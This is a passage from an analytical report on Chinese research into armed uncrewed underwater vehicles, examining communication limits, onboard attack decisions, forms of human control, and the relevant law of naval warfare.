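| Handling a fault | Seconds for a leak, days for a weak battery | Partly, with more reliable parts | Well for a leak, less well for unfamiliar faults | The vehicle in an emergency, otherwise a person |
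| Changing a search route | Hours | Often, with alternative routes | Fairly well, in prototypes | A person, or the vehicle within set limits |
| Classifying a contact | Minutes | No | Unreliably if the sonar data are ambiguous | The vehicle provisionally, then a person if the data can reach one |
| Releasing a weapon | Minutes | Yes, by holding fire | No rating from Yan and colleagues | A person, unless the navy delegates it |

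### How ready the software is

Yan and colleagues identify four difficulties in the "weak observation-communication environment": sensing, navigation, decision-making, and communication links with low bandwidth, delays and poor reliability. To decide well, the software would have to analyse targets, track changes in the vehicle's surroundings and reorder its tasks.

Their evidence on whether a vehicle can decide well enough is a set of ratings on the nine-level technology readiness scale. To be rated level 7 or higher, a prototype has to work in its actual operating environment.

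| Technology | Readiness according to Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Modular construction, fuel cells | 7–8 |
| Route planning, obstacle avoidance, formation-keeping | 5–6 |
| Methods based on large AI models, including for perception and decisions | 1–4 |

The hardware is ahead of the software, and the software ratings cover only basic behaviour. Yan and colleagues cite no test data for them and do not rate the classification of hostile contacts or the release of weapons. A readiness level also does not include an error rate, so software at level 6 may have worked in a realistic trial without anyone having measured how often it fails over three months.

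Yan and colleagues say that testing a vehicle for its full service period would take too long and cost too much, and that neither accelerated tests nor simulations can fully replace testing at sea. They conclude that most intelligent functions are still laboratory demonstrations or prototypes, and that engineers have yet to verify their reliability or agree on certification standards. The assessment is sober even though their university develops such vehicles and would benefit from sounding more optimistic.

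The unexplainable learned decisions that Yan and colleagues warn about would also be hard to correct. If a vehicle lets a submarine pass, engineers may be unable to tell whether it judged the risk correctly or mistook the submarine for a whale, so they wouldn't know what to fix. A commander would find it harder to predict what the software would do next time. One method Yan and colleagues discuss trains the software on past data, but the software adapts poorly to new surroundings once aboard. An opponent would therefore have reason to create situations missing from the training data.

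Yan and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to let large vehicles make decisions about a whole mission, but they also expect crewed platforms to keep command while uncrewed craft deal with dangers and threats. They call this "people in the system, no people in the equipment" (体系有人、装备无人). A Chinese study of undersea combat, *水下攻防对抗体系及其未来发展* ("Underwater attack and defence systems and their future development"), divides roles similarly, with crewed submarines mainly in command and uncrewed systems scouting and providing firepower.

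Both forecasts show that some Chinese specialists expect poor links and still plan for human command, though neither forecast is official doctrine. Human command still depends on communication. A commander in a submarine a few kilometres away would have a better acoustic link than one on shore, but the navy would again have to send a crew into the area.

### Holding fire

A vehicle may be lost if it fails to avoid a net, but if it holds fire it misses only a chance to attack. A navy can therefore leave the decision to attack with a person even when communication is poor, but it then gives up attacking targets that would leave before that person could answer.

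A simple calculation shows what this choice depends on. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is what the software takes it to be, $V$ the value of hitting the right target and $C$ the harm of hitting the wrong one, both compared with holding fire. Firing has the better expected result only if

$$p > \frac{C}{C+V}$$

If the navy considers a wrong hit ten times as bad as a missed opportunity, $p$ must be above 91%. In the earlier example, a single flag from the classifier gives only 8%. The formula does not include the data rate. Losing the link removes the option of asking, but whether to fire still depends on the evidence and on how people value the outcomes. Someone who thinks a person must approve every attack would reject the calculation altogether.

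The main argument against holding fire is that it may defeat the purpose of an armed patrol. The China Maritime Studies Institute (2024), at the US Naval War College, summarises a paper from the Chinese navy's Submarine Academy that discusses placing UUVs near chokepoints for an ambush and sending them on long autonomous patrols. An ambush requires a weapon that is ready when a target comes close. If the vehicle has to let every target pass, it can only carry out surveillance.

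How often that would happen depends on how close submarines pass to the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle's torpedoes have a useful range of 5 km and a submarine passes at 10 metres per second. The submarine stays within range for about 17 minutes if it passes directly over the vehicle, 10 minutes if its closest approach is 4 km, and under 5 minutes if its closest approach is 4.8 km. The vehicle would need about 12 minutes to surface, send a sonar image, get an immediate answer and dive back to 100 metres using the slower satellite link in the earlier example, or six and a half minutes using the faster one.

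Permission could therefore arrive in time for some attacks but not others. The person would have more time to decide if the vehicle detected the target before it came within range. There would be less time to attack if the vehicle lost contact with the target while climbing, or had to wait for the person to think. The case for onboard decisions is weakest in waters with nearby gateways and strongest where asking permission would also reveal the ambush.

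Jamming strengthens the case for letting a vehicle decide onboard whether to fire. If a vehicle always holds fire without a link, an opponent can prevent it from firing by destroying a gateway or jamming the signal. But a vehicle free to fire whenever its link fails would be more dangerous, because a broken modem or an acoustic shadow zone could remove human control by accident. Under the stricter rule, a vehicle can still track and report targets, and an opponent who doesn't know its orders has to treat it as a threat.

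A navy could also give permission in advance. In the Chinese study of undersea combat, the attacker acts either on instructions from a higher command post or on a preset strategy. Advance orders might allow the vehicle to attack any submarine inside a certain area between certain dates. A person would have approved that type of attack, but the vehicle would still have to decide whether a particular contact fits the description.

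If a navy wants a vehicle to ambush targets where it can't receive permission in time, the navy has to delegate some decisions to the vehicle. But the navy chooses that mission, and could instead lay mines, send a crewed submarine, install communication gateways or accept that some targets will escape.

### Other reasons to decide on board

Even if the link were instant, silent and never interrupted, some pressure for autonomy would remain, but reaction time would matter less. At three knots, a person watching live sonar could usually steer around a net, as pilots of remotely operated vehicles do with obstacles. For a vehicle this slow, reaction time is a reason for autonomy mainly because sound takes so long to carry a message to the operator and a reply back.

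Staffing would still matter, because if someone has to watch each vehicle around the clock in eight-hour shifts, five vehicles need 15 people. US Navy officers Landreth and Pfau modelled operations with several UUVs from one submarine and found that crew size was the limiting factor. Autonomy does not remove the need for people, since a drone fleet also requires mission planners, maintenance staff and analysts, as Furgolle points out. But these people don't have to watch a screen continuously while the vehicle is at sea.

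Saving on crews favours autonomy, but the price of the vehicle may count against it. Yan and colleagues say that one highly reliable large vehicle could cost ten million or even a hundred million, presumably in yuan. A navy would probably supervise such a vehicle more closely than an expendable one.

The longer a vehicle's mission, the more surprises and faults it has to handle, and the less power it can spare for the computing needed to handle them. A 100-watt computer uses about 34 kilowatt-hours on the 14-day patrol, which would take around 170 kg of lithium-ion cells at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. That is more than three times the total weight of the largest vehicle in Furgolle's "portable" class, but it is manageable for an XLUUV. Large vehicles are therefore better able to run capable software, as well as carry heavy weapons.

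Navigation drift affects both the need for decisions and their quality. By the sixth day of the patrol, the vehicle has travelled about 800 km. Yan and colleagues credit Norway's HUGIN Endurance with an error of no more than 0.01% of the distance travelled, or 80 metres over 800 km. It uses aids including sonar, terrain matching and acoustic beacons, which a vehicle trying to stay silent could not use freely. An error of 0.5% would be 4 km, though some errors partly cancel out when a vehicle runs back and forth.

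The software has to decide when a more accurate position fix is worth the risk of exposure. Navigation drift also makes it less reliable to limit attacks to a pre-approved area, which is the main substitute for asking permission. If the approved area is 10 km wide, a vehicle with a 4 km position error may attack outside it even though its calculated position is well inside.

Poor sensing also makes onboard decisions both more necessary and harder, and a better communication link would not fix this. If sensor data were clear, a fixed rule might be enough. But underwater sonar data are often sparse and ambiguous, as Vishwakarma and colleagues explain, and echoes can produce false returns. Furgolle adds that active sonar uses a lot of energy, while passive sonar works mainly at low frequencies and needs a long towed array. The vehicle therefore has to compare several explanations for a sound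 and decide whether to wait, move closer or give up.

In the classifier example, three independent flags in a row raise the probability of a submarine from 8% to 97%, and 73% of submarines would produce them. If poorer sonar meant the classifier flagged only 70% of submarines and 20% of other contacts, passing the 91% threshold would take seven flags in a row, which only 8% of submarines would produce. A rule that only counted consecutive flags would miss nearly all the real targets, so the software would have to weigh mixed evidence. Poorer data would therefore require more judgement from the software while making that judgement less reliable. In practice, successive measurements from the same position often repeat the same error, so even seven flags could be misleading.

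A person with a perfect link to the vehicle would face the same ambiguous sonar data, though they might have other intelligence to compare it with. *Demand and Method Discussions for Intelligent Decisions of Torpedo Attacking* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the Submarine Academy paper on ambushes and patrols, lists uncertain observations and the difficulty of deciding in time among the main problems for torpedo attacks.

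How much these limits matter depends on the missions that military doctrine sets. Zhang and Hua (2024), of the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, write in *Study on the development and application of foreign extra-large unmanned underwater vehicles* that XLUUVs can seal off important sea routes, make asymmetric strikes and deliver payloads covertly. They studied foreign vehicles to inform China's own development. The missions they describe are difficult to combine with frequent contact. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, describe Chinese vehicles as focused on defence and reconnaissance in nearby seas, where the navy could install gateways and keep crewed ships within reach.

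## Chinese research on attack decisions made on board

A newspaper report and three journal papers describe Chinese work on vehicles that make part of an attack decision themselves. The newspaper report covers a sea trial, and the papers discuss or simulate attacks. Only one of the four cites poor communication as a reason for autonomy.

An attack involves several decisions. If the vehicle on the hypothetical patrol picks up the sound of a submarine, a person or the software has to identify the sound, check that orders allow an attack, plan the approach, judge whether the position is good enough to fire from, and release the weapon. Software that plans the approach well may be useless for identifying the target.

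### The 2010 sea trial

In July 2021, the South China Morning Post's *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s* described a trial in which a UUV reportedly found, identified and torpedoed a dummy submarine without human help. Liang Guolong and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University ran the trial in 2010, with military funding. Their paper reportedly appeared in the university's journal a few days before the article.

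The vehicle patrolled about 10 metres below the surface along a programmed route. The engineers had placed a dummy craft that imitated the noise of a submarine. When the vehicle's sonar picked up this noise, the software switched to a combat mode. The vehicle circled and pointed its sonar at various sources of sound, while the software filtered out background noise and tried to identify the target. The vehicle then fired an unarmed torpedo, which reportedly hit the dummy.

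Liang and colleagues called this China's first attempt to simulate sinking a submarine "with the complete absence of humans in an open environment". If the account is accurate, the software made every decision from identifying the target to releasing the torpedo. But the engineers had in effect approved the attack beforehand, because they chose the area, supplied the target and left the torpedo unarmed. The trial therefore tested only whether a vehicle could attack alone, so it doesn't show whether the navy would allow this in a war.

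Liang wrote that every subsystem needs "completely independent decision-making capabilities" because nobody is aboard. On a crewed submarine, sonar operators adjust the equipment as conditions change and use their eyes and ears to judge what they have found, and the captain makes the final decision. The newspaper mentions that an enemy could interrupt communication with commanders, but it presents this as a danger of such vehicles, not as the reason for building them.

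The engineers presumably left people out of this trial because they wanted to test the software. Poor communication would not have forced them to, since a vehicle 10 metres down can surface in about 20 seconds, at the rate of climb in the earlier surfacing example, and then use radio.

### Doubts about the account

What is publicly known about the trial comes from the newspaper's report. CCAS's *Chinese Magazine Claims China Tested an Underwater Drone*, an Indian summary that dates the report to 8 July, repeats it almost word for word and adds no independent evidence. The War Zone's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* noted that the journal's website did not list the paper at the time, so outsiders could not check the newspaper's claims against the original.

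The location is also an inference. The South China Morning Post concluded from partial coordinates on a map in the paper that the trial took place off Fujian province, "in or near the Taiwan Strait".

David Hambling, writing in *Forbes*, thought a university was unlikely to handle even an unarmed torpedo in early tests, and suggested that the engineers may have only simulated the launch. The War Zone, which relays his argument, responds that Harbin Engineering University began in 1953 as a military engineering institute and still has close ties to the armed forces. This military background makes a real launch more believable but doesn't confirm it.

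Hambling also pointed out that the newspaper had previously reported extraordinary Chinese weapons that never materialised, including a laser assault rifle. The reporter, Stephen Chen, also wrote the story about China's low-frequency radio station that gave dimensions that differed from the official ones. His report on the trial is also inconsistent. He writes that the vehicles work mostly individually and could patrol in packs only after upgrades, but later writes that they have improvements that let them move as a fleet and attack one target from several positions.

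The summary above the article says the software identified the dummy's "origin", which suggests it could tell one country's submarine from another's. The article itself says only that the software tried to determine the "nature" of the target. Recognising a submarine is much easier than establishing whose it is, and an armed vehicle would have to do both to avoid attacking a friendly one.

Even a genuine hit would be weak evidence of reliability. The report doesn't give the number of attempts, other ships nearby or false alarms. The engineers also chose the dummy's noise, so they may have prepared the software to recognise it. An opponent's submarine would try to be quiet, and its exact sound might not be in the software's records.

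The War Zone points out that a torpedo of ordinary size would also need a large vehicle to carry it. China first displayed the HSU001 nine years after the trial. Harbin may have used an earlier vehicle that China has never shown, or a small torpedo, but the newspaper does not give the dimensions of the vehicle or the torpedo.

### The Submarine Academy's discussion

In April 2023, Ma and colleagues at the navy's Submarine Academy in Qingdao published a paper on torpedo attacks. They go through the decisions a commander makes in an attack and consider how each would change on an uncrewed vehicle. The paper contains no experiment.

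A crewed submarine can launch a torpedo and steer it by wire. Ma and colleagues write that a UUV can't yet do this, so it should carry torpedoes that find the target by sound. A commander on a crewed submarine also keeps adjusting the approach as the target moves. On a UUV, software would have to make these adjustments because, they write, underwater communication is too poor for the vehicle to rely on a person.

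Of the four sources, this is the clearest example of Chinese specialists giving communication as a reason for autonomy. Their reasoning makes sense for the approach to the target, because an operator 30 km away would need 40 seconds for each acoustic exchange and every correction would arrive late. But releasing the weapon needs only one answer, and the delay in correcting the approach doesn't mean that a person can't give it.

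Ma and colleagues write that a vehicle with a poor communication link receives data of uneven quality, some of it old, and has to combine this with what its own sensors detect. They call this the first and hardest problem to solve, because an attack depends on knowing what the target is and how it is moving.

Their example missions involve more contact than this might suggest. In one, several vehicles travel to the waters outside an enemy base. Scouting vehicles report a submarine to a command vehicle or a command centre on shore, and the others attack once they receive instructions, either by sound or by satellite after surfacing. In an ambush closer to home, a vehicle surfaces regularly for orders or searches alone along a planned route. When it finds a target, it can attack on command or guide its mother submarine or another force to the target. In both missions, the vehicle carries out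 the attack by itself but may attack only after receiving an order.

Their other main argument is that a surprise attack needs a quick decision, and existing methods are rarely both fast and trustworthy. Yet elsewhere in the paper they write that a UUV usually faces little urgency, because it is cheap, risks no crew and mostly waits in ambush. They recommend that it normally take the time to observe the target carefully and prepare the attack. A vehicle with time to observe may also have time to request permission, although the target could leave in the meantime.

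#### Two modes of weapon control

Ma and colleagues describe two ways of controlling a UUV's weapons. In the semi-autonomous mode, the commander is "in the loop" and can intervene in the launch as the situation requires. In the autonomous mode, the vehicle launches the weapon by itself while the commander is "on the loop" and only monitors it.

Ma and colleagues use "in the loop" more loosely than usual. The term normally means that the vehicle may not fire until a person approves. In their usage the commander can intervene, but they do not specify whether the commander must approve each launch or can only stop one. They also do not specify what the vehicle should do in either mode if the link fails.

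They acknowledge that people have very little control over the launch in either mode, compared with a commander on the spot. They call handing authority to an autonomous weapon a very serious matter and insist that its decisions be accurate and trustworthy. But they do not give an acceptable error rate or explain how the navy would measure trustworthiness.

They propose using machine learning. Software could learn to combine sensor data by training on many simulated battles and a few real trials, then improve by trial and error against a simulated opponent. They cite promising Chinese research on air combat, although combat aircraft have much better sensors and communication than a submerged vehicle.

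They think machine learning already recognises patterns fairly well, but doesn't represent knowledge or reason logically well enough for real equipment. They recommend combining it with older simulation methods and starting with narrower problems, such as recognising the tactical situation, choosing a firing position or planning the approach.

### A classifier for firing positions

The academy had already worked on one of those narrower problems. *Data-driven Autonomous Decision-making Method for the Effective Position of AUV Torpedo Attacks* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes software trained to judge whether a vehicle is well enough placed to fire at a surface ship. Guo was a master's student at the time. All four authors also worked on the 2023 paper, and both papers acknowledge a defence innovation fund under the same partly masked grant number. The two papers are therefore one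 line of research rather than independent evidence.

Guo and colleagues argue that an AUV's own software has to decide quickly and accurately because no commander takes part. They do not mention communication as a reason for autonomy. It may be an unstated assumption, though, since with a good enough link a commander could take part from a ship or from shore.

The older way to judge a firing position is to simulate attacks from different places and estimate the chance of a hit. Guo and colleagues object that this method assumes the target keeps a steady course and speed, so it ignores the target's attempts to escape and errors in the estimate of its movement. Their simulation allows for both and gives the chance that the torpedo's own sonar will detect the ship. Simulating one situation took 4 minutes 29 seconds on the academy's computer. A ship moving at 10 metres per second would travel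 2.7 km in that time, so the result could be out of date before the vehicle received it.

To avoid this delay, the team simulated 8,000 situations in advance, each described by five numbers about the target's distance and movement. At the stated speed, running these simulations one after another would have taken about 25 days. The team then used the results to train the software to predict only whether the chance of detection is above a chosen threshold.

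In the paper, the commander sets this threshold to suit the mission. The main test used 70%. A commander might require at least 80% if the attack's success matters most, or accept about 60% if the opponent has probably discovered the vehicle, whose survival would then have to come first. This gives the commander real influence over the decision, but only in advance. If the opponent discovers the vehicle while it is out of contact, the software would have to infer this and lower the threshold itself.

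The 2023 paper treats a UUV's survival as much less important than a crewed submarine's, which suggests less need to lower the threshold for firing. The same research group therefore gives two different answers to whether a vehicle should fire sooner when an opponent finds it.

#### Results

The team compared three standard methods. A support vector machine finds a boundary that separates good positions from bad ones. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of simple tests. XGBoost also combines many trees, but builds each new one to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

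| Method | Correct answers | Approved positions that met the threshold | Good positions it found | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93.7% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 19.36 s |
| Random forest | 95.9% | 93.6% | 85.4% | 0.87 s |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 1.58 s |

The overall accuracy overstates how well the software performs, because only about a fifth of the positions were good and software that rejected every position would be right about 80% of the time. In 1,000 typical situations, XGBoost would approve about 196 positions, 17 of which would fall below the threshold, and reject about 18 good ones. Some of these errors would hardly matter, since a position with a 69% chance of detection counts as bad and one with 71% counts as good.

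XGBoost finds more good firing positions than the other two methods, but a navy more worried about firing from a bad one might prefer the random forest. The paper does not make clear whether the times are for a single decision or a whole set, but all three methods are much faster than running the simulation again. The computer had an ordinary laptop processor, so software like this would not need much power aboard a vehicle.

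The academy also tested XGBoost in six simulated sea areas where sonar worked better or worse than in the training data. It scored at least 0.924, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the test used only 50 situations per area, all from the same simulation as the training data. If that simulation misrepresents the sea or how a captain would respond to a torpedo, the software learns the same mistake and this test can't reveal it. Guo and colleagues recognise that data in a real battle would arrive late and contain larger errors, and they plan to work on incomplete data next.

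None of these figures measures whether the vehicle has identified the right ship. Every simulated target is an enemy, so software that is correct 96.5% of the time could still recommend a position for torpedoing a ferry. The study also leaves out decoys and anti-torpedo weapons, and a torpedo that detects a ship may still miss it.

This judgement would be fairly easy to share with a person. Five numbers would fit in a much shorter message than the 100-byte contact report, so a computer aboard a ship 30 km away could run the same software and a commander could reply after about 40 seconds. The commander could not use the numbers to check whether the vehicle had measured them correctly or identified the target correctly.

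### A submarine, a fibre and an explosive vehicle

*Simulation of Anti-Submarine Warfare Model of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) models an attack in which a crewed submarine makes the early decisions. The team works at Northwestern Polytechnical University, and its lead author was a master's student. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian fund, funded the work. The team wanted to build a reusable software module for combat simulations, because such simulations help to assess weapons and bring them into service sooner.

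In the model, the submarine finds and identifies the target, decides to attack and launches the UUV. An optical fibre connects the two. The submarine steers the UUV towards the target and receives its position and other data. It then orders the UUV to switch on its own sonar, which ends the guided stage. The UUV then searches for the target, follows it and strikes it.

The UUV carries the explosive itself and is destroyed in the attack, rather than firing a torpedo. In this respect it is closer to a wire-guided torpedo than to the vehicle on the hypothetical patrol. A person has already chosen the target, and the software takes over only to find it again and hit it. This delegates much less to the software than sending an armed vehicle to search a strait for ten days.

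Cao and colleagues don't name poor communication as a reason for autonomy. In their model, the fibre gives the submarine a good link to the UUV, and the submarine uses the incoming data to judge when the UUV should switch to its own sonar, to improve the chance of completing the mission. The UUV still takes over for the last stage. A person might be able to keep supervising it if the fibre stayed connected, but the model includes no order to break off the attack once the sonar is on. The simulation ends only when the UUV hits the target or runs out of range.

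The simulation software also gives people a smaller role than the paper describes. In the text, the submarine's crew judges when to order the sonar on, but in the flow chart the sonar switches on automatically once the UUV is close enough. The simulation therefore doesn't test how well or how quickly a person would make that judgement.

The detection module counts any sufficiently strong sound as a target, without checking whether it comes from a submarine, a merchant ship or a whale. This hardly matters in the published scenario, which has only one target, but the module would need an identification step before anyone could use it to study mistaken attacks in busy waters.

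In that scenario, the submarine launches the UUV less than 3 km from the target, and the UUV finds and hits it. Cao and colleagues report one successful run but no hit rate. The run shows that the parts of the software work together, which was the study's purpose, but not how often a real vehicle would succeed.

The scenario's coordinates lie in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. The strait is an obvious place to study submarine warfare, but university researchers' choice of coordinates is weak evidence of the navy's plans.

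### What each source hands over

| Source | Institution | Reason for autonomy | What the software decides | What a person does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 trial, reported by the South China Morning Post | Harbin Engineering University | No crew aboard | Identification, approach and release | Programs the route and sets up the test | One reported hit on a dummy |
| Ma and colleagues | Navy Submarine Academy | Poor communication, speed, no crew aboard | Approach and firing position, and release in one mode | Can intervene, or only monitors | Discussion without a test |
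| Guo and colleagues | Navy Submarine Academy | Speed, no commander taking part | Whether a firing position is good enough | Sets the threshold | 8,000 simulated situations |
| Cao and colleagues | Northwestern Polytechnical University | Completing the mission | Final search, tracking and strike | Chooses the target, launches and steers | One simulated attack |

Communication limits therefore explain less of this research than the general argument for onboard decisions suggests. They matter most during the approach, when a person would have to keep sending corrections. The other reasons for deciding on board are mostly the lack of a crew and the need for speed. A perfect link would weaken both reasons but not remove them. A remote commander could replace the captain, but would still take longer than software to compare firing positions.

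### Research, capability and policy

A published study shows that researchers obtained a result under stated conditions. A trial shows that real equipment did the task at least once. A fielded capability means that naval units have the vehicle, its weapons and people trained to use them. A policy of use determines who may order an attack and what the vehicle may do without approval. A navy may field a vehicle that can attack alone and still require it to wait for approval. It may also plan for autonomous attacks long before its software is good enough.

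None of the three papers reports a test at sea. If the newspaper's account is accurate, Harbin's work was a trial, and it would show that China attempted a complete autonomous attack as early as 2010, but not that the equipment could repeat it against a real submarine.

The later papers give some reason to doubt that the trial solved the main problems. None of the three cites the trial, although all were submitted after Liang's paper reportedly appeared. In 2023, the Submarine Academy still described the combination of sensor data and rapid decision-making as unsolved. Secrecy could explain this, since one part of a military research system may not know what another has achieved. A simpler explanation is that hitting a noisy dummy in a prepared test was much easier than finding and identifying an opponent's submarine.

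None of these sources shows that China has fielded a vehicle that can choose and attack a target on its own. Ma and colleagues write that UUVs "commonly" use semi-autonomous and autonomous weapon control, but they take these two modes from a 2017 article on weapon control and their examples of military UUVs are foreign, so the statement may not describe equipment in Chinese service. The 2025 parade is evidence that China has large vehicles and wants others to believe they can attack, but the official commentary did not explain who would authorise a shot.

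The sources contain no policy of use either. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a navy is unlikely to publish its firing orders in an engineering journal. The academy's demand for accurate and trustworthy decisions shows that some naval researchers take the risk of delegation seriously, but their advice doesn't bind commanders.

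## What human control can mean when the link is intermittent

In the Submarine Academy's two modes of weapon control, a commander can intervene in an attack or only monitor it. A submerged vehicle that loses its link may leave the commander unable to do either. But the commander may already have chosen the target, or restricted where the vehicle may fire. Human control has five parts, and a navy can keep some of them while losing others:

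- **Knowledge.** Someone knows enough about the situation and the weapon to foresee what it will probably do.
- **A decision about the target.** Someone chooses a particular vessel, or a class such as "any submerged submarine".
- **Limits.** Someone fixes where and when the weapon may attack.
- **The ability to stop.** Someone can call off the attack after it has begun.
- **Responsibility.** An identifiable person answers for the result.

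Operators can stop an attack only if the link is working at that moment, and their knowledge of the situation goes out of date while the vehicle is silent. The targets and limits they set beforehand can still hold during a loss of contact, provided that the software and navigation work. People can also be held responsible for an attack made out of contact, but this requires evidence. If an opponent sinks the vehicle before it reports, investigators may never learn why it fired.

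### Two phrases for human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses a different phrase, requiring designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that this wording kept an ambiguity from the directive's 2012 version.

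Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it deliberately does not mention a human in the loop. In his account, appropriate judgment means an informed human decision before the use of force. American officials oppose "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

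The difference between judgment and control matters most when contact is rare. A commander can exercise judgment days before the weapon is used, whereas control suggests continuing power over it. A commander might meet the American standard of judgment before the vehicle leaves port, but many campaigners would probably say that control ended when it dived.

American policy may be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about any revision that would curtail human judgment. Targeting guidance from April 2026 already envisages systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring", which is especially difficult to do continuously under water.

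### Four test cases

A moored mine floats on a cable above an anchor. A person chooses its position and sets its sensors, perhaps to react to the noise and magnetic field of a large ship. The explosion may come months later. The person has a forecast of which ships will use the channel, but nobody examines the ship that sets off the mine. Many mines have no receiver, so someone has to send a minesweeper to remove the danger. The U.S. Department of Defense directive excludes mines, although they leave people less control than many of the weapons it covers.

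**A homing torpedo** acts on a much more recent decision. The commander of a crewed submarine chooses a particular target using current sonar data, and at 20 metres per second the torpedo covers 5 km in just over four minutes. The crew can redirect or stop it only while its guidance wire is intact.

The torpedo's own sonar may then find the wrong vessel. Suppose it searches a 90-degree sector out to 1.5 km, an area of about 1.8 square kilometres. If there is one other ship per 20 square kilometres on average, the chance that at least one is in the sector is about one in twelve. A crew hunting a submarine can reduce the risk by setting a minimum depth that keeps the torpedo away from surface ships. The US directive classes homing weapons of this kind as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's search area.

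**A vehicle authorised to attack within a set area and period** gets its permission before launch. Suppose the orders for the hypothetical patrol allow the vehicle to attack any submerged submarine in a strip 100 km long and 10 km wide. Once the vehicle has travelled for two days and patrolled for ten, the commander's decision may be 12 days old. The commander had intelligence about which submarines might pass, but no evidence about the one the vehicle eventually attacks. The commander can recall the vehicle only if it is listening or surfaces on schedule.

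Under the U.S. Department of Defense definitions, this vehicle is an autonomous weapon. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, but a general class such as "any submarine" doesn't count as one.

The torpedo searches 1.8 square kilometres for at most about four minutes, while the vehicle's permission covers 1,000 square kilometres for ten days. Area multiplied by time is about two million times larger for the vehicle. This figure shows how much more opportunity there is for the situation to change after the decision, but it does not measure the danger, since few submarines may pass and the vehicle can reach only part of the strip at once.

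A commander who uses an armed vehicle that waits on the seabed makes two decisions: to place it there and, perhaps months later, to send an activation signal. At that point, headquarters may know that an enemy fleet is leaving port, but it doesn't have the vehicle's sonar data and may not know whether the vehicle still works.

Before activation, headquarters can prevent an attack by sending nothing. Afterwards, it has to get a second signal through to the vehicle. Control also depends on what activation permits. If the permission covers one expected fleet for an hour, the human decision is recent and fairly specific, but permission covering any submarine for a month gives the vehicle even more freedom than the one on the ten-day patrol.

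| Case | What a person decided | Time before attack | Evidence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moored mine | Position and sensor settings | Days to years | Forecast of traffic | Usually none |
| Homing torpedo | A particular target | Minutes | Current sonar data | Only while the wire holds |
| Vehicle with an area and period | A class of target and limits | Up to 12 days | Intelligence from before launch | If it listens or surfaces |
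| Vehicle on the seabed | Position, then activation | Months, then minutes or longer | Current intelligence, but no data from the vehicle | Easy before activation, uncertain afterwards |

### Legal duties

Anews notes that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. The duty of distinction requires warring parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The duty of precaution requires them to take feasible steps to verify targets and protect civilians. Even against a lawful target, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive.

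The best-known statement of these duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977, but its rules on attacks apply to naval warfare only where it may affect civilians on land. For attacks between vessels, lawyers rely on customary law and the San Remo Manual of 1994. The manual is an influential restatement of the law by experts, but it is not a treaty.

The duty to take precautions includes cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. This duty is difficult to apply to a vehicle out of contact, because an error may not become apparent to anyone. When precautions must be taken also depends on when the attack begins. If each torpedo launch is a separate attack, someone arguably has to consider precautions shortly before each one, whereas a commander could take most of them before the vehicle leaves port if the whole patrol counts as one attack.

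Hague Convention VIII of 1907 contains specific rules for mines and torpedoes:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

The convention also requires every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. If a navy stops watching its anchored mines, it must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. The text covers contact mines, whereas many modern mines react to noise, magnetism or pressure. The San Remo Manual has broader rules, including one that navies must record where they lay mines. The protocol on mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons excludes anti-ship mines at sea.

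If an uncrewed vehicle lays mines while its position estimate is 4 km off, the navy's record of where the mines are will also be wrong. The navy's warnings may then direct neutral ships away from safe water and into the minefield.

An armed vehicle that can return to port is not clearly a mine or a torpedo, and the 1907 convention has no rule for what it must do when its link fails. The closest existing rule requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after a person loses control of them. A similar rule for armed vehicles would prohibit ten days of independent attacks.

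### Neutral and hostile submarines

Submarines are nearly always warships, so a vehicle hunting them is less likely to attack civilians than one hunting surface ships. It is harder to tell which country a submarine belongs to, because a submerged submarine shows no flag and does not broadcast its identity.

Sonar operators compare a submarine's propeller rhythm and machinery tones with earlier recordings. This may identify the class, and good recordings may identify the individual boat. But China and Vietnam both operate Russian-built Kilo-class boats, so an operator who recognises a Kilo in the South China Sea cannot tell from its class whose it is. Boats that are quiet or have changed their machinery are harder to identify.

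In the earlier classifier example, three independent flags raised the probability that the contact was a submarine to 97%. Suppose one submarine in four is neutral or friendly and sounds just like the hostile ones. The probability that the contact is hostile would then be 73%. More flags could not raise it above 75%, which is still below the 91% needed to justify firing in that example. The vehicle would need outside information, such as the areas assigned to friendly boats.

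A navy could have the vehicle send a sound signal asking the submarine to identify itself, but the signal would reveal the vehicle, and a neutral crew would have no reason to know the right reply. A navy could also warn neutral countries to keep out of an area. This would make a neutral submarine less likely to be there, but under the San Remo Manual, declaring a zone does not release a navy from its duties towards vessels inside it.

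### Design options

A person can take part in each attack decision if the vehicle must send a short contact report and wait for approval before attacking. This delays the attack slightly and may expose the vehicle, and the person has to rely on a description of the target generated by the software. Even so, headquarters can compare the reported position with the areas assigned to its own submarines, which could prevent an attack on a friendly boat but would rarely reveal a neutral one. The approval should also expire after a few minutes, because the vehicle could otherwise use it against a different contact.

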